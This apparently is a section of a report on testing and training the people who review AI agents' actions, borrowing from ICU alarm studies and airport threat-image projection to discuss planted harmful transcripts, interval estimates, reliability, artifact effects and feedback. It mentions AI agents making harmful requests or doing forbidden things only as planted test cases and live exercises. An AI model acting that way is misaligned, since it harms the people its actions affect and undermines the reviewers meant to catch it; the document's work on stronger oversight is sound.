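A course can also change the alarms themselves, which makes its effect on people hard to measure. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, gave 60 nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit six four-hour workshops. The nurses learned, for example, to prepare patients' skin for electrodes and to adjust alarm limits. Observers watched the unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after the course.

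| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms recorded | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 (79.5%) | 255 (48.9%) |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
| Effective responses | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |

The share of alarms that got an effective response rose by eight percentage points, but there was no control group. The alarms' positive predictive value (PPV) more than doubled over the same period, and people respond more to alarms that are usually right, so the nurses might have answered more of them even if they had learned nothing about responding.

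The counts also don't show whether patients were safer. Before the course there were more effective responses than true alarms, so every true alarm could have had one. Afterwards there were 267 true alarms and 245 effective responses, so at least 22 true alarms had none. Yousefinya and colleagues did not publish the responses to true and false alarms separately. True alarms nearly doubled, which suggests that the patients or the alarm settings differed between the two periods. The fall in false alarms is still worthwhile if the course caused it.

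### Practice for people who review AI

None of these experiments trained people to review AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations teach overseers to recognise signs of their own fatigue, but they did not test such training. If the earlier findings carry over, practice on cases where the monitor was wrong would help more than a talk about fatigue or automation bias.

Anthropic's study of dangerous commands could be extended to test whether practice helps. It planted only one command per tester, so it measured how many people caught the command but not whether they learned from it. Researchers could tell half of the testers immediately whether they had caught the first command, then later show everyone a second command of a different kind. If 13.6% of the testers without feedback caught the second command, as in the original study, about 140 people in each half would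 give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that share.

### How many planted cases to use

Planted cases can also measure how well a reviewer does, but a small number gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a company plants 20 harmful transcripts and the reviewer finds 14, or 70%. The Agresti–Coull method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, adds about 1.92 to the number found and 3.84 to the number planted:

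adjusted share = (14 + 1.92) ÷ (20 + 3.84) ≈ 0.668

margin = 1.96 × √(0.668 × 0.332 ÷ 23.84) ≈ 0.189

The interval runs from 48% to 86%, so a reviewer who misses half of all harmful transcripts and one who misses a sixth could both plausibly get this score. The table shows how the interval narrows for a reviewer who keeps finding 70%.

| Planted cases | Found | 95% interval | Time at 6 minutes each |
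|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 86% | 2 hours |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 10 hours |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 40 hours |

Comparing reviewers with one another raises a separate question, which Buser and colleagues studied as reliability. This is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. A test with reliability *r* that becomes *k* times as long has a reliability of

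*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

At the airport, about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, while the images were still fairly hard. By the formula, 400 images would give about 0.9, which Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. In practice, the number needed for 0.9 rose from 357 to 728 over the four years, as scores bunched near the top. Hofer and Schwaninger had seen the same problem at other checkpoints, where an easy set of images gave scores too similar to tell screeners apart.

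An AI company with a handful of reviewers can rarely plant 400 cases for each, but it could pool their results. If ten reviewers each judged 20 planted cases and together found 140 of the 200, the confidence interval would be about 63% to 76%. The uncertainty would be somewhat larger if all ten saw the same 20 cases. The pooled result is precise enough to show whether the team misses a tenth of harmful transcripts or a third, but not to rank its members.

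Counting only the harmful cases found would reward people for flagging everything. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of 333 cabin-baggage screeners, individual screeners flagged between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags, though a few of those bags may have contained real prohibited items. Systems for checked baggage can avoid this problem by also showing harmless bags with known contents. A company could likewise include harmless transcripts that look suspicious, and report needless stops alongside missed harm.

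### Making planted cases work

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases, in which case a high score means little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured this effect at an airport in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In a test, 83 professional screeners found poorly aligned threats about 6.5 percentage points more often than well-aligned ones. Without such flaws, the airport's miss rate on planted images would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

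That distortion is small, but the problem could be worse with transcripts. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that planted items in other fields may not yet look real enough to be useful. A fake transcript might name a customer who does not exist, or show an agent misbehaving more crudely than real agents do. Planted transcripts would probably be harder to recognise if testers produced them by inducing real agents to misbehave in a copy of the system.

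Planted errors can change how people respond to real ones, even when the two are indistinguishable. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the company plants 100 more harmful ones. A reviewer who assumes that a harmful request is a test will be right ten times out of eleven. That assumption does no harm if the reviewer still refuses the request. The company should therefore reveal that a request was planted only after the reviewer has decided, and should count it as a miss if the reviewer approved the request because it seemed to be a test.

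Buser and colleagues warn that airports also have the reverse problem, because screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no planted image. They recommend keeping covert tests with real objects, which also check the bag search that follows an alarm. The equivalent for AI would be a live exercise in which an agent does something forbidden in a safe environment, to test whether the reviewer both notices and stops it.

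Telling people the correct answer after every case can make them miss more rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments that found this, including one on road hazards in which rarity made people miss more only when they received feedback. A long run of "correct, nothing there" seems to teach people to expect nothing. Exaggerated feedback about misses had the opposite effect in a breast-screening task, making people too ready to report a problem. Reviewers probably do not need a message after every harmless alert they dismiss, but they should still be told about their needless stops. A weekly summary of misses and needless stops might be a reasonable compromise, though the experiments do not settle the question.

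Planted cases also take time from real ones. The reviewer in the earlier example has time for 80 of the day's 109 alerts and, taking them in random order, reaches about 6.6 of the 9 real ones. Adding three planted alerts a day, about the airport rate, would lower this to 6.4. If the reviewer had been catching 70% of the real alerts they reached, they would now have to catch 72% to find as many as before. With 20 planted alerts a day, they would have to catch 83%, and would reach only about 62 of the planted ones in a five-day week.
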